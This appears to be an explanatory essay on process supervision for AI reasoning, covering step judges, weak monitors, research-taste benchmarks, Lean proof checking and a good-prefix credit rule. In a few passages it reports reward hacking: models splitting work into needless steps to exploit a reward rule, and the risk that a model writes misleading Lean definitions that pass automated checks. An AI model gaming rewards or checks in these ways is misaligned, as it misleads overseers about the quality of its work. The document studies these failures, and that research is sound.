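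This is the Hamiltonian cycle problem, a standard example of an NP problem. A computer can check a proposed solution to an NP problem quickly, meaning that the work grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size. Nobody knows a method that always finds a round trip that quickly, and nobody has proved that no such method exists.

*Peer-Predictive Self-Training for Language Model Reasoning* (2026) describes solving a mathematical problem as finding a chain of deductions from the starting point to the conclusion, and verifying as checking whether a given chain connects the two. If a solver has ten plausible deductions to choose from at each of 20 steps, there are 10²⁰ possible chains, but a judge has to read only the one the solver submits.

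A model can also learn to check solutions without learning to write them. *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* (2025) considers judges whose scores come from a language model's own probabilities of writing each solution. It proves that such a judge can score correct solutions above incorrect ones by a fixed margin, even if training raises its chance of writing a correct one by no more than a constant factor. If that factor is 20 and the chance starts at one in a billion, the judge can score correct solutions higher and still write one at most 20 times in a billion.

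### Checking by asking questions

In an interactive proof, a weak verifier questions a much more capable prover instead of reading a finished solution. Suppose a color-blind woman has two balls that look identical to her, and a friend says that one is red and the other green. She holds them behind her back, flips a coin to decide whether to swap them, then shows them to him again and asks whether she did. He can always answer correctly if the balls differ, but if they are identical he can only guess, and he would get 20 rounds right about once in a million attempts. After 20 correct answers, she can be almost certain that the balls differ, although she still can't see the difference.

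Around 1990, computer scientists proved that a fast verifier can use questioning of this kind to check any answer that a computer could work out with a reasonable amount of memory, no matter how long the computation took. Such answers include who wins from a given position in many board games, for boards of any size and with a limit on the number of moves. In principle, then, someone who plays Go badly could confirm that a strange move wins. But the prover would need to have established with certainty that the move wins, and AlphaGo had only an estimate of its chances when it played move 37.

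These results assume a precise claim and an agreed standard of proof. "The balls differ in color" and "Black wins from here" are precise, and the verifier knows in advance which answers would refute them. In Byrnes's airplane project, the claim that it is worth asking a supplier about tempering temperatures is imprecise and has no agreed standard of proof. The AI and the auditor could disagree about what "worth asking" means, and no sequence of questions would settle it, because the answer depends partly on facts that neither of them has yet. Debate between models borrows from the theory of interactive proofs, but a person who chooses the more convincing side doesn't get the theory's mathematical guarantee.

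### Valid steps and worthwhile steps

On the five-town map, starting with the road from A to C is legal, since the road exists and the traveler hasn't been to C yet. But it makes the trip impossible to complete. B has roads only to A and C, so the trip has to use both, and adding the road from A to C would close a loop that leaves out D and E. A judge can see that the move is legal by looking at one road, but has to consider the rest of the map to see that it is a mistake.

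Judging whether a step follows is therefore very different from judging whether it is worth taking. In this problem, perfectly judging whether a step is worth taking is about as hard as solving the whole problem. Suppose a judge could always tell whether an unfinished trip could still be completed. On a map of 30 towns, she could start anywhere, check the roads leading onward one at a time, and take the first that still allowed the trip to be completed. By repeating this in each town, she would complete a trip after at most 435 checks (29 + 28 + … + 1). So a judge who can't find the trip herself must sometimes be wrong about which steps are worth taking, even if she is never wrong about which are legal.

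The solver can help by showing the judge the whole plan. She can then confirm that the trip works by checking its 30 roads, and she no longer has to predict anything. Similarly, AlphaZero's queen sacrifice makes sense to someone who sees the moves that follow. But a working plan may not be the best one. If the traveler wants the shortest trip, the judge can easily add up the distances, but there is no known quick way to confirm that no shorter trip exists.

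A complete plan is also unavailable for much important work, such as Byrnes's airplane project, where the next step depends on the supplier's reply.

Even validity can be hard to judge if the steps are too big. "2⁶¹ − 1 is prime" is a valid line in a proof, but a judge would need a computer or a further argument to confirm it. A judge can demand smaller steps, but the solver then has to write a longer solution before checking becomes easy.

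Current AI systems seem to be better at meeting accepted standards than at deciding what is worth doing. Hall and Myers (2026), in *Can AI Out-Research My PhD Advisor?*, found that the latest models could improve on the study designs in a prominent political scientist's published papers, but usually couldn't choose better research questions. The finding concerns producing research rather than judging it, but a judge scoring the choice of question would need the skill these models lack.

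### How well models check their own work

The generation-verification gap is the difference between a model's ability to write correct answers and its ability to recognize them. *Hard2Verify* (2025) measured it for individual steps on very difficult math problems. Three models wrote solutions and then checked their own steps, while human annotators decided which steps were right. The "solve rate" was the share of steps that the annotators considered correct, and the "verification rate" was the share on which the model's verdict matched the annotators'. For all three models, the verification rate was higher than the solve rate on all but a few problems. *Hard2Verify* concludes that a verifier may not need to be as powerful as the model it checks.

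This comparison is a weak test, however. If 40% of a model's steps are correct, a judge that marks every step wrong will match the annotators 60% of the time. If 70% are correct, a judge that marks every step right will match them 70% of the time. Both judges match or beat the solve rate without checking anything. *ProcessBench* provides better evidence. On that benchmark, o1-mini found most of the first errors in olympiad-level solutions and rejected few correct ones. This shows that o1-mini could check the steps, but it was probably better at math than most of the models whose work it checked.

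The gap between checking and producing is less dependable for facts. A reader can check a deduction line by line, but a judge has to know or look up whether "this alloy melts at 1,370°C" is true. *The Future of Facts* (2026) compares the gap to the difference between recognition and recall, since people often recognize a name they couldn't have recalled. It also discusses work that found no gap for one model on a set of factual questions, and work in which models were better at generating answers than at verifying them. It attributes the absence of a gap to the model's training data having covered those facts well.

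When a model can verify answers better than it can generate them, training can close the gap. *The Future of Facts* describes research in which a model's abilities to generate and verify converge as it repeatedly learns from its own verdicts. Training against a fixed judge can make a model produce better answers than the judge could, but once the model writes only what the judge would accept, the judge's verdicts can't improve it further.

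### Judges trained on easier problems

People can label easy problems reliably even when they can't label hard ones. Hase and colleagues (2024), in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Easy Training Data for Hard Tasks*, note that physicists who hold or are studying for doctorates can get as many as 40% of difficult physics questions wrong, so training on their answers to such questions would teach a model many mistakes. The researchers found that models given easy examples, such as third-grade questions, did almost as well on college-level questions as models given college-level examples.

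Sun and colleagues (2024), in *Easy-to-Hard Generalization*, applied this idea to judges. They trained outcome and process reward models on easy problems, then used them to evaluate a stronger model's attempts at harder ones. They also used such a judge to provide step-by-step rewards in reinforcement learning on problems that no person had labeled. If judges generalize from easy to hard problems better than solvers do, people could supervise work beyond their own ability by labeling only what they understand.

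The later *ProcessBench* results are mixed. The PRM trained on PRM800K's labels for MATH problems still accepted most correct solutions to olympiad problems, which are mostly harder, but it found a smaller share of the errors in incorrect olympiad solutions than in incorrect solutions to grade-school problems.

Harder problems also aren't necessarily unfamiliar. Many olympiad solutions use algebra that a judge could learn from easier problems, in longer and less obvious sequences. Training on easier problems should therefore help a judge decide whether each line follows. It would help less in deciding whether it is worth swapping the votes up to the first tie in the election problem, if nothing in the easier problems resembled that step. Studies that vary only difficulty can't show how a judge treats a method absent from its training problems.

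### Following a stronger model's reasoning

A weaker judge can check a stronger model's solution only if the solution includes enough of the reasoning. In *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models*, Roytburg, Sridhar and Ippolito (2026) measured how useful the chains of thought of 12 open reasoning models were to much smaller models, with 3.8 billion parameters or fewer. They gave a small model the beginning of a chain of thought, let it finish the problem, and repeated this with longer and longer beginnings. A reasoning model's "transfer utility" is the small models' average accuracy across all these beginnings. The roughly 84,000 chains of thought covered competition math, law-school logic puzzles and graduate-level science questions.

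The more accurate models tended to write reasoning that was less useful to the small models. The correlation between accuracy and usefulness was −0.39, where −1 would mean the two rankings were exactly opposite. Individual models varied a lot.

| Model | Accuracy | Rank for transfer utility (of 12) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B | 81% | 11 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 76% | 9 |
| Kimi-K2-Thinking | 70% | 1 |
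| DeepSeek-R1 | 70% | 3 |
| Magistral-Small | 62% | 12 |
| OpenReasoning-32B | 58% | 2 |

Kimi-K2-Thinking and DeepSeek-R1 were among the four most accurate models and still ranked first and third, so a capable model can write reasoning that weaker models can follow. Both wrote long, repetitive chains of thought. GPT-OSS-120B wrote more concisely and probably left out steps that a smaller model needed.

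Roytburg and colleagues then asked weak monitors to judge whether complete solutions were correct. Some of the wrong solutions were natural failures. In others, a larger model had inserted a wrong answer midway and carried it through to the conclusion. The results depended on the subject:

- On math, monitors did better with models that had high transfer utility. They caught more of the wrong solutions, and a larger share of the solutions they rejected were really wrong. The correlation with that share was 0.90 for inserted errors, and 0.84 after allowing for length.
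- On the logic puzzles, high transfer utility also went with fewer unjustified rejections, but the monitors didn't catch more errors.
- On the science questions, the apparent benefit disappeared after allowing for length. Roytburg and colleagues suggest that the monitors lacked the factual knowledge to check the claims.

A judge may reject a valid solution because it can't follow the reasoning. Judging by the math result, this seems less likely when the reasoning spells out more of its steps. But 12 models is a small sample, and the correlation doesn't prove that making a model's reasoning more useful to small models would make it easier to check. Weak monitors also struggled most with natural errors, the kind that matters in practice. On a score that combines missed errors and unjustified rejections, a monitor's result for GPT-OSS-120B on math fell from 0.83 with inserted errors to 0.47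 with natural ones.

Roytburg and colleagues suggest using transfer utility in process supervision. The measure closely resembles a *Math-Shepherd* soft label with a deliberately weak completer, so it would encourage a model to spell out its steps but would share that label's bias against clever steps that the completer can't use. By contrast, the scores of an existing process reward model that they tested had almost no correlation with transfer utility, so training on them would give a model no particular reason to write for a weaker reader.

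### One good proposal in a million

Judging whether a step is worth taking becomes much harder when good steps are rare. In *Thoughts on “Process-Based Supervision” / MONA*, Byrnes argues that because the AI is trying only to satisfy the auditor, the auditor must be able to pick out a good proposal from 1,000 or 1,000,000 similar ones that wouldn't advance the project, not just confirm that the good one is reasonable.

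Suppose one of a million proposals is good. An auditor that always accepts the good one and accepts only 1% of the others still passes about 10,000 bad proposals. If the AI learns to make any proposal that passes, it has about one chance in 10,000 of making the good one.

Extra audits help a great deal if their errors are independent. Three independent audits, each with the same 1% error rate, would let through about one bad proposal in the million. But auditors who all lack the same context about the project would tend to make the same mistakes, so a second audit would catch few of the 10,000 that the first one missed.

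The result also depends on how often the AI's proposals are good. The auditor in this table accepts all good proposals and 1% of bad ones.

| Share of proposals that are good | Bad proposals accepted for each good one | Chance that an accepted proposal is good |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 0.09 | 92% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 10 | 9% |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 10,000 | 0.01% |

This matters for language models, which learn from human text and start with many sensible proposals. Under the formula from GX-Chen and colleagues, two responses with equal rewards keep their starting ratio. If one in ten of an AI's proposals were already good and the checker approved 1% of the bad ones, about 92% of its proposals would be good after training. That error rate might be good enough for routine engineering. A novel method that the AI almost never proposes is in the bottom row, and approval doesn't separate it from the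 many bad ideas that look just as promising.

An error rate of 1% is also optimistic. *SoundnessBench* (Ho, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 models on 1,099 machine-learning research proposals reconstructed from conference submissions. On average, the models approved 74.0% of the unsound proposals. A stricter prompt reduced this to 19.9%, but the models then approved only 36.1% of the sound ones, which made them about 1.8 times as likely to approve a sound proposal as an unsound one. If one proposal in a million were good, filtering at that ratio would raise the share of good ones to less than two in a million.

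The labels came from conference reviewers' soundness scores, so some of the models' "errors" may be cases where the reviewers were wrong. Still, the stricter models rejected almost two-thirds of the proposals that reviewers considered sound, which is a high rate of false rejection for a judgment that should be easier than deciding which research is most worth doing.

### Letting results do the selecting

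The selection problem is easier when someone can test the proposals and measure the results. If each trial costs $10, testing all million proposals would cost $10 million. Testing only the 10,001 that the auditor accepts would cost about $100,000 and would still identify the good one. The auditor's 10,000 mistakes waste money, but the AI doesn't learn from them. The auditor therefore mainly has to avoid rejecting the good proposal, whereas an auditor working without trial results also has to reject almost all the bad ones.

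If the reward is success + λ × approval, with λ = 1, a bad proposal that fools the auditor earns 1 and a good proposal that the auditor accepts earns 2. If the reward is approval alone, both earn 1.

AI systems already do well at some research when they can see results. In *TasteVal*, Sherburn (2026) tested 20 models on eight open-ended problems in AI research. Each model designed an experiment, a separate coding agent ran it and reported the results, and the model used them to design the next one. Sherburn measured how much experimental computation a model needed to match a human expert's score. Claude Opus 5.5, the best model, was 2.3 times as efficient as the best expert attempt on each task (plausible range 1.15 to 4.37), at about a thirtieth of the cost of an average expert's run.

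Opus 5.5 didn't have to predict which experiment would work, because a poor choice used some computation and gave it information. Anthropic uses a similar setup for AI agents that work on alignment failures in other models. Each agent proposes a method, trains a model with it for about half an hour, checks the result on safety benchmarks, then tries again. Anthropic considers this work comparatively safe to automate because benchmarks measure whether a fix works, so the result doesn't depend on fallible human judgment.

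That reasoning is sound only to the extent that the benchmark measures what people want. Farquhar and colleagues designed MONA for cases in which an AI can raise its score without doing the task properly. In those cases, selecting by results would also select for cheating.

### Judging proposals without results

In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) tested whether models can judge research before anyone has done it. They had Claude Opus 4.6 write 135 proposals for AI safety experiments and recruited ten safety researchers to score them from 1 to 5. Four researchers scored each proposal, discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. The final test contains 92 pairs of proposals in which one researcher was strongly confident in both scores and the scores differed by at least two points. Models had to predict which proposal in each pair that researcher preferred.

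The best model, Claude Fable 5, was right on 60% of the pairs. Other researchers' scores agreed with the labels on an estimated 77%. When Baig and colleagues counted only the 50 pairs in which one other researcher had scored both proposals, agreement was 83%.

Even the 60% may overstate what the models can do. If all 19 models in the comparison had guessed on 92 pairs, the luckiest would typically have scored close to 60%. Fable 5 probably has some skill, since its accuracy rose from 48% to 60% when it reasoned for longer, and by a similar amount when it scored proposals one at a time. However, the newer models that Sarah Wang tested in November 2026 scored near chance, and GPT-6.2 Astra scored below it.

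Some of the failure comes from applying the wrong standard. The researchers and the models had the same instructions not to focus on how well each proposal answered its question, but the models often did so anyway. Fable 5 was right on 69% of the 74 pairs whose proposals answered different questions, which implies that it was right on only about a quarter of the other 18, worse than guessing. When Baig and colleagues removed the question, models improved by 17 points on those pairs. A judge with this bias would train a model to write proposals that closely fit the question, whether or not they were worth pursuing.

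Before discussion and filtering, the researchers agreed with one another on 53% of comparisons, which is barely better than chance. Discussion alone didn't raise agreement, which was 49% afterward. Agreement reached 68% only for comparisons where a researcher was strongly confident after discussion, and requiring a clear difference in scores raised it further. A developer who used all the researchers' judgments for process supervision would therefore be training largely on noise. Keeping only the clear cases would leave few labels and probably exclude many of the most unusual proposals, since people are less likely to feel confident about those.

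The disagreement may have more charitable explanations. One model wrote all the proposals, so many pairs may have been about equally good, and disagreement about those would be reasonable. A commenter on *TASTE* also estimated that the researchers spent only about ten minutes on each proposal, including discussion, and pointed out that the models used little text to reason and couldn't search the web. More time might help both the researchers and the models, but it wouldn't show who was right, because the labels record what researchers preferred and nobody carried out the proposals to see which produced better research.

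### Where judgments become guesses

Judges can meaningfully assess steps in written math and logic well beyond their own ability, as long as the solver breaks the argument into small steps and the judges score only whether each one follows. They don't need to have thought of the method or to see where it leads. This kind of process supervision shouldn't prevent a model from learning a new proof technique, except through the judges' ordinary errors. A proof checker can remove most of those errors when the model writes its proof in a formal language.

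A judge who scores only validity can't tell the model which valid steps are useful, so the model has to learn that from the final answer. This may matter little in math, since Lightman and colleagues' process reward model chose among solutions about as well when neutral steps, which made no progress, counted as good. Developers who want to preserve unfamiliar methods could therefore stop asking judges whether a step makes progress, as long as they don't also reward the model for adding valid but useless steps.

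In fact-heavy science, a weaker judge needs evidence as well as a clear argument. If a solution depends on how a protein behaves, spelling out the deductions won't help a judge who doesn't know whether the starting claim is true. The solver can cite measurements the judge can look up, but for a new discovery there may be none until someone runs the experiment.

In engineering and much experimental research, a judge can screen proposals for obvious flaws and leave the choice among the rest to results. The judge's limits then matter mainly when a good idea looks flawed. In those cases, developers have to decide how far they trust their measure of success, because good results can make up for the judge's low rating only if training is allowed to reward the idea for succeeding.

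A judge's rating of a step is closest to a guess when the step's value depends on distant consequences, nobody can write out the whole plan, and results will arrive too late to train on. Long-term safety research and many policy decisions meet these conditions. The delay also rules out outcome supervision, so developers can't get around the judge's limits by rewarding results. A model trained on the approval of weaker judges could still become more careful and make fewer errors that those judges can see, but it would tend to choose the same problems to work on as they would.

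## Formal proof checkers as step judges

In mathematics, software called a proof checker can already judge steps on validity alone. It reads a proof written in a formal language and checks that every step follows from what came before. Lean is the most popular proof checker among mathematicians, according to *Lean for the working mathematician* (Taylor, 2026). Lean comes with Mathlib, a large library of definitions and theorems that it has already checked.

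### What Lean checks

In Lean, the equation 3(x + 2) = 21 and a solution to it could look like this:

```
example (x : ℤ) (h : 3 * (x + 2) = 21) : x = 5 := by
  have h1 : x + 2 = 7 := by omega
  omega
```

The first line states that if x is a whole number and 3(x + 2) = 21, then x = 5. The second line states that x + 2 = 7 and uses omega, a small program for whole-number arithmetic, to prove it. The last line uses omega again to reach x = 5. Each time, omega produces a much more detailed proof, and Lean's core, the kernel, checks it against a short list of fixed rules.

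If the second line were 3x + 2 = 21, as in attempt B in the first example of wrong steps, omega would fail and Lean would report an error. But Lean would accept the line 6(x + 2) = 42, which is true but useless, and the solution that starts by trying x = 4. The kernel's rules concern only whether one expression follows from others, so a method can't be rejected for being unusual.

Like other judges, Lean needs big steps broken into smaller ones. This puts new methods at some disadvantage, because a standard theorem may already be in Mathlib, while a new theory has to start from its definitions. A model can always overcome this disadvantage by writing more, but writing more may not persuade a human judge who finds the whole approach implausible.

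### Training on a checker's verdicts

*Calabi-Yau at 50* (2026) notes that DeepMind built AlphaProof, its theorem-proving system, around Lean from the start. AlphaProof learned much as AlphaZero did. Its moves are tactics, which are instructions such as omega. Lean carries out each tactic and returns either an error or whatever remains to be proved. Every tactic earns a reward of −1 until the proof is complete, so a proof with 12 tactics earns −12 and one with 20 earns −20. Each step gets its own reward, but the reward is the same for every step, so it favors only shorter proofs.

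AlphaProof also guides its search with a network that estimates how many more tactics a proof needs. The network may underrate a strange position, so a learned judge still influences which proofs AlphaProof tries. But the estimate isn't part of the reward, and when a strange route succeeds, training corrects the estimate.

Most other provers get a single reward for the whole proof. DeepSeek-Prover-V2 (2025) received a reward of 1 if Lean accepted its proof and 0 if not. This reward equals the product of the step scores from a judge that makes no mistakes. With such a judge, methods A and B from the earlier example would get equal approval, and B would keep its lead at any value of λ.

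A model learns nothing from a reward for complete proofs when every attempt fails, which is common on hard theorems. AlphaProof addressed this by training on easier variants of the target problem. DeepSeek had a larger model break the theorem into intermediate results, then, early in training, penalized proofs that left those results out. It found that this improved accuracy on harder theorems. But the penalty also applies to valid proofs that take a different route, so even with a perfect checker, preferences that a designer adds to the reward can discourage new methods.

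### Learned graders of ordinary proofs

Mathematicians write most proofs in prose, which Lean can't check. DeepSeekMath-V2 (2025) therefore used a language model as the grader. The grader learned from experts' marks to give a proof 1 if it was complete and rigorous, 0.5 if it was sound overall but had small errors or missing details, and 0 if it had a fatal flaw. DeepSeek then trained another model to write proofs that scored well.

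False rejection is again possible, because the grader has to determine what counts as a missing detail. A step that is obvious to an expert in a technique may look like a gap to everyone else. The grader could also report flaws that weren't there, so DeepSeek trained another model to check for this.

In its highest-compute setting, the system searched for a proof that passed all 64 readings by the grader. Suppose the grader wrongly rejects a familiar valid proof in 1% of readings and an unfamiliar one in 10%. The familiar proof passes all 64 readings 53% of the time (0.99⁶⁴), and the unfamiliar one about 0.1% of the time (0.9⁶⁴). These error rates are made up, but they show how requiring a proof to pass every reading can turn a small bias against unfamiliar proofs into rejection of nearly all of them.

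The system still earned a gold-medal score on the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad problems and 118 out of 120 points on the 2024 Putnam, a contest for undergraduates. These results suggest that a system with a learned judge can do well on competition problems, but they can't show whether the judge would pass a new idea in research, because the contest problems already have human solutions.

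### The Riemann hypothesis

On November 20, 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with Claude. The hypothesis, from 1859, concerns how the prime numbers are distributed. A formal checker accepted the proof, though people couldn't follow it. Alpöge published no paper, only about 17 million lines of Lean, which Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*, describes as likely more Lean than people had ever written.

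The next day, Lean's community certified the proof without anyone needing to understand the argument. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that dozens of people compiled the code, two tools confirmed that it proved exactly the statement in Mathlib, and several independent checkers accepted the result. Two of those checkers have formal proofs that they can't accept a false proof.

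People have since tried to shorten and explain it. *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (Rubinstein, 2026) records the versions and checks, and *The Riemann Hypothesis for humans* (Holtz, 2026) offers a short derivation.

| Version | Date | Length | Complete? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alpöge and Claude, in Lean | November 20 | 17 million lines | Yes |
| Rubinstein's guide, in prose | November 22 | 265 pages | No, it rests on 13 unproved hypotheses |
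| Shortened proof in Lean, compact edition | November 25 | 76,000 lines | Yes |
| Shortened proof in Lean, readable edition | November 25 | 300,000 lines | Yes |
| Holtz's derivation, in prose | December 2 | Short | No, it leaves out a key bound |

Luke Sernau, working with Claude and colleagues at Anthropic, made the proof more than 200 times shorter in five days. The checkers accepted the shortened proof as readily as the original, which means much of the original length was unnecessary. *Human Mathematicians Can't Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Landymore, 2026) quotes Alpöge as betting that most of it would prove unnecessary. But the versions in ordinary mathematical prose were still incomplete in early December.

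Tao (2026), in *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, ranked three results announced on November 20 by how well people had digested them, and put this one last. He put first a result about fluid flow by Alpöge and two others, who had heavy AI assistance. That result had both a readable proof and a Lean version, so formal proofs don't have to be obscure. Quanta Magazine's *AI Proved the Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis. What Happens Now?* (2026) describes another AI proof that human experts have worked through, of a weaker relative of the Riemann hypothesis.

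A human step judge might well have stopped the Riemann proof. Alpöge's announcement included a sketch of the argument, and an expert told Quanta Magazine's *Transformation* dispatch that "it reads like it was written by an insane person". The expert added that the Lean code was the only reason to take it seriously. One of Claude's suggestions helps explain this reaction. The argument uses theta lifts, which turn one kind of highly symmetric function into another. To handle a sum over prime powers up to X, Claude proposed chaining together about √X lifts, or about 1,000 when X is a million. Alpöge expected this to astonish other mathematicians.

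The expert was reacting to a few pages of summary, and might have accepted the individual steps if given more time and detail. But a judge who scores plans during training also sees something closer to a summary than a finished proof.

On the same day, the mathematician Ravi Vakil posted a 940-page draft proof of the same hypothesis, which Alessandro Masullo had written without AI. Several people using AI models reported problems in it within about eight hours (Torres, 2026, *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*). Masullo's proof was readable but had flaws, whereas the other proof was correct even though nobody could read it.

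### Are its methods new?

Nobody knows yet how new the methods are. The Lean and Mathlib communities refer to the proof's "new ideas" and look forward to hearing them explained. Tao's first impression was that the proof uses the full power of modern work on the Langlands program (a web of conjectures linking number theory to other fields) and on arithmetic geometry. Both are established areas. Zador writes in *An Atlas of the Riemann Proof* that, as far as mathematicians can tell, the proof needed no new kind of mathematics.

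Zador also used Claude to sort the steps of five formal proofs into 35 fields. The Riemann proof covered the equivalent of 12 fields, and 29% of the links between its steps joined different fields. Both figures were the highest of the five. This would fit a proof whose novelty lies in how it combines known tools. But the evidence is rough, because Zador is not a mathematician, the sorting was automatic and relied partly on file names, and the proof's large amount of unnecessary material might have added fields it didn't need.

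New combinations of known tools also matter to the claim that process supervision limits novel reasoning, since a judge who knows each tool can still find it absurd to use them together. The proof is good evidence that a checker will accept such a combination. It is weaker evidence about training, because a mathematician guided Claude and we can't tell from a finished proof which rewards gave the model its abilities. AlphaProof and the other provers are better evidence that a model can learn from a checker's verdicts. Together, the proof and these provers are strong evidence that reliable step checking need not keep a model from unfamiliar methods.

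Part of the appeal of process supervision was that a person had both read and approved the reasoning. Formal proof checkers also separate reading from approval, since Lean can verify every step of a proof even if nobody has read it. The people who certified the Riemann proof ran their checks on an inert copy in case the source files contained malicious code. This was a sensible precaution because nobody had read the 17 million lines, and the certificate would have been just as valid if the files had contained such code.

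Publishing an explanation next to the formal proof doesn't necessarily help. Torres describes a paper by Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen showing that the Lean proof released with OpenAI's Navier–Stokes result does not correspond to the written one. A reader of the written proof then studies an argument the checker never examined.

### The statement still needs a human judge

A checker guarantees that a proof establishes its formal statement, but not that the statement means what people think it means. Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician at Imperial College London, gives an example in his Xena blog post *“…and the proof is checked in Lean”* (2026). Under Fermat's Last Theorem, aⁿ + bⁿ never equals cⁿ for positive whole numbers when n is 3 or more. A natural way to write this in Lean uses ℕ, Lean's natural numbers, which include 0. That version is false because 0³ + 0³ = 0³.

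An expert would spot this at once, but other statements are much harder to check. Buzzard describes a formal statement of the Hodge conjecture, a famous problem in geometry, that depends on more than 10,000 lines of definitions outside Mathlib. The Riemann hypothesis was an easy case because experts had already vetted its statement in Mathlib. Of 290 results that OpenAI released with Lean code in October 2026, Buzzard counts about 38 whose code doesn't state the paper's main theorem. OpenAI never claimed that it did, but a reader who saw only that the code had passed could easily assume so.

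Automated checks can't ensure that a formal statement means what it appears to mean. Sonny, in *What "Lean-Verified" Means, and What It Does Not*, built small Lean files that appear to prove falsehoods such as 2 + 2 = 5. Three of them passed every automated check because their definitions were misleading, which could only be discovered by reading the definitions. A model that can write its own definitions during training could learn to do the same. Developers can prevent this by setting the statement in advance, as Mathlib did for the Riemann hypothesis. A badly translated statement then does less harm, since the model still learns to prove what the statement actually means.

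Software has the same problem. Lean can also verify programs. In *When AI Writes the Code, Who Proves It Works?* (Lorica, 2026), Lean's creator, Leo de Moura, discusses the growing importance of specifications, which state what a program must do. Suppose the specification for a sorting program requires only that the output be in order. A program that always returns an empty list satisfies it, and Lean will confirm this. The specification must also require that the output contain the same items as the input. A person has to notice the omission, although reading two conditions is far easier than reading the program.

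For most other work, nobody can write the specification. In *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, Mowshowitz (2026) quotes the AI safety researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky as expecting the methods behind the proof to extend to "anything you can definitely test". That covers more than Lean does, including code with good tests, but it leaves out Byrnes's question of whether to ask a supplier about tempering temperatures. For a question like that, the judge has to be a person or a model trained on people's judgments, and either can reject a good idea because it is strange.

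## Supervising only some steps, or only the explanation

Developers who can't use a proof checker can still choose where a judge's scores count. Some training methods use step scores only on failed attempts, or only where the scores agree with the result. Another approach scores only an explanation of the model's reasoning, not the reasoning itself.

### Credit for the start of a failed solution

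Outcome supervision gives nothing to a solution that goes wrong on its last line. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Save the Good Prefix*, use a step judge to recover some of that lost credit. The judge sees only solutions whose final answer is wrong, and training uses its scores only to locate the first error. The steps before that error are the "good prefix". Credit then works as follows:

- In a solution with the correct answer, every step earns 1.
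- In a failed solution, the steps in the good prefix earn 0.5.
- Steps from the first error onward earn 0.

As in GRPO, training then compares these credits with the average for a group of attempts at the same problem.

Failed solutions often start with correct steps. In 3,000 failed attempts by a small model, 88% had at least one correct step before the first error, and this correct prefix made up 34% of the steps on average. Liu and colleagues also had a model try each of the 30 problems in the AIME 2025 competition 32 times, then continue 32 times from each correct prefix. On eight problems, every original attempt failed but at least one continuation succeeded, while the reverse happened on one problem. The continuations had more chances to succeed, since a problem with 32 usable prefixes got 1,024 more tries, but they show that some failed attempts could still have reached a correct answer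 from their early steps.

The rule should help most on problems that a model almost never solves, because the model learns nothing from outcome supervision when every attempt fails. Liu and colleagues prove this for a simplified problem with two options at each step and only one correct path. If the path has 20 steps, a model choosing at random succeeds about once in 2²⁰, or a million, attempts. Under outcome supervision, the number of attempts needed to learn the path grows exponentially with its length. With credit for the correct steps before the first error, it grows roughly in proportion to the length. The proof assumes a judge that always finds the first error. The problem also has only one correct path, so a model could not find a second, unfamiliar method.

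The experiments used three small models and eight sets of math problems. The table gives average accuracy.

| Model | Outcome reward only | Step scores blended with outcome | Good-prefix rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Base | 33.7% | 31.8% | 35.4% |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | 36.6% | 35.2% | 38.0% |
| Qwen3-4B | 42.9% | 39.8% | 44.8% |

The blended reward put 80% of its weight on the average step score and did worse than a reward that ignored the steps. The good-prefix rule did best, though part of its lead came from a change in how training scales rewards. With the same change, outcome rewards alone reached 34.0%, 37.0% and 43.3%, so the rule itself added 1.0 to 1.5 points.

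The share of problems a model solves at least once in 128 attempts is a better clue to rare methods than average accuracy, since a method that appears once in 100 attempts can still count. On two years of AIME problems, this share was 2.5 to 6.6 percentage points higher with the good-prefix rule than with outcome rewards. The gain was only about two to four problems out of 60, and Liu and colleagues did not check whether the extra solutions used different methods. Still, the rule didn't seem to reduce the range of problems the models could solve.

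The models also learned to exploit the rule by splitting their work into needless steps, which put more text ahead of the first error. Liu and colleagues corrected the rule by withholding credit from the last stretch of text before the error. A problem that had taken one model 26 steps took four after the correction. The change reduced the splitting and raised average accuracy by a point, but Liu and colleagues say that a more principled solution is needed.

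### A strange method that works, and one that nearly works

The election problem shows how this rule applies to an unfamiliar method. The ordinary way to reach the answer, 42, is to count cases, and the clever way is to swap the names on every vote up to the first tie. Suppose some attempts end with an arithmetic error, such as 210 − 168 = 52.

| Attempt | Outcome supervision | Good-prefix rule |
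|---|---|---|
| Counts cases, gets 42 | 1 | 1 |
| Counts cases, slips at the end | 0 | 0.5 until the slip, then 0 |
| Swaps votes, gets 42 | 1 | 1, whatever the judge thinks of the swap |
| Swaps votes, slips at the end, judge accepts the swap | 0 | 0.5 until the slip, then 0 |
| Swaps votes, slips at the end, judge rejects the swap | 0 | 0 from the swap onward |

The judge never sees a successful solution, so it can't penalize a strange one. When a strange solution narrowly fails, its reward depends on whether the judge accepts the swap. If the judge accepts it, the model learns to keep the idea and fix the arithmetic, so the new method does better under this rule than under outcome supervision. If the judge rejects it, the near miss earns no more than it would have without a judge, while near misses that use the ordinary method earn 0.5.

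This difference matters when two methods compete. In the earlier example, method A succeeds 60% of the time and method B succeeds 90% of the time. Suppose the judge always accepts A's opening step and always rejects B's. With a credit of 0.5 for a good prefix when the solution fails, A's opening step earns 0.80 on average (0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 0.5). B's earns 0.90, because it gets no credit for failures. B therefore stays ahead by 0.10, whereas adding approval to the reward with λ = 1 put it 0.25 behind. A would take the lead only if the credit exceeded 0.75. Liu and colleagues found that accuracy was stable for credits from 0.3 to 0.7 and dropped below that of outcome supervision at 0.9, though their experiment doesn't show whether the drop came from losing methods like B.

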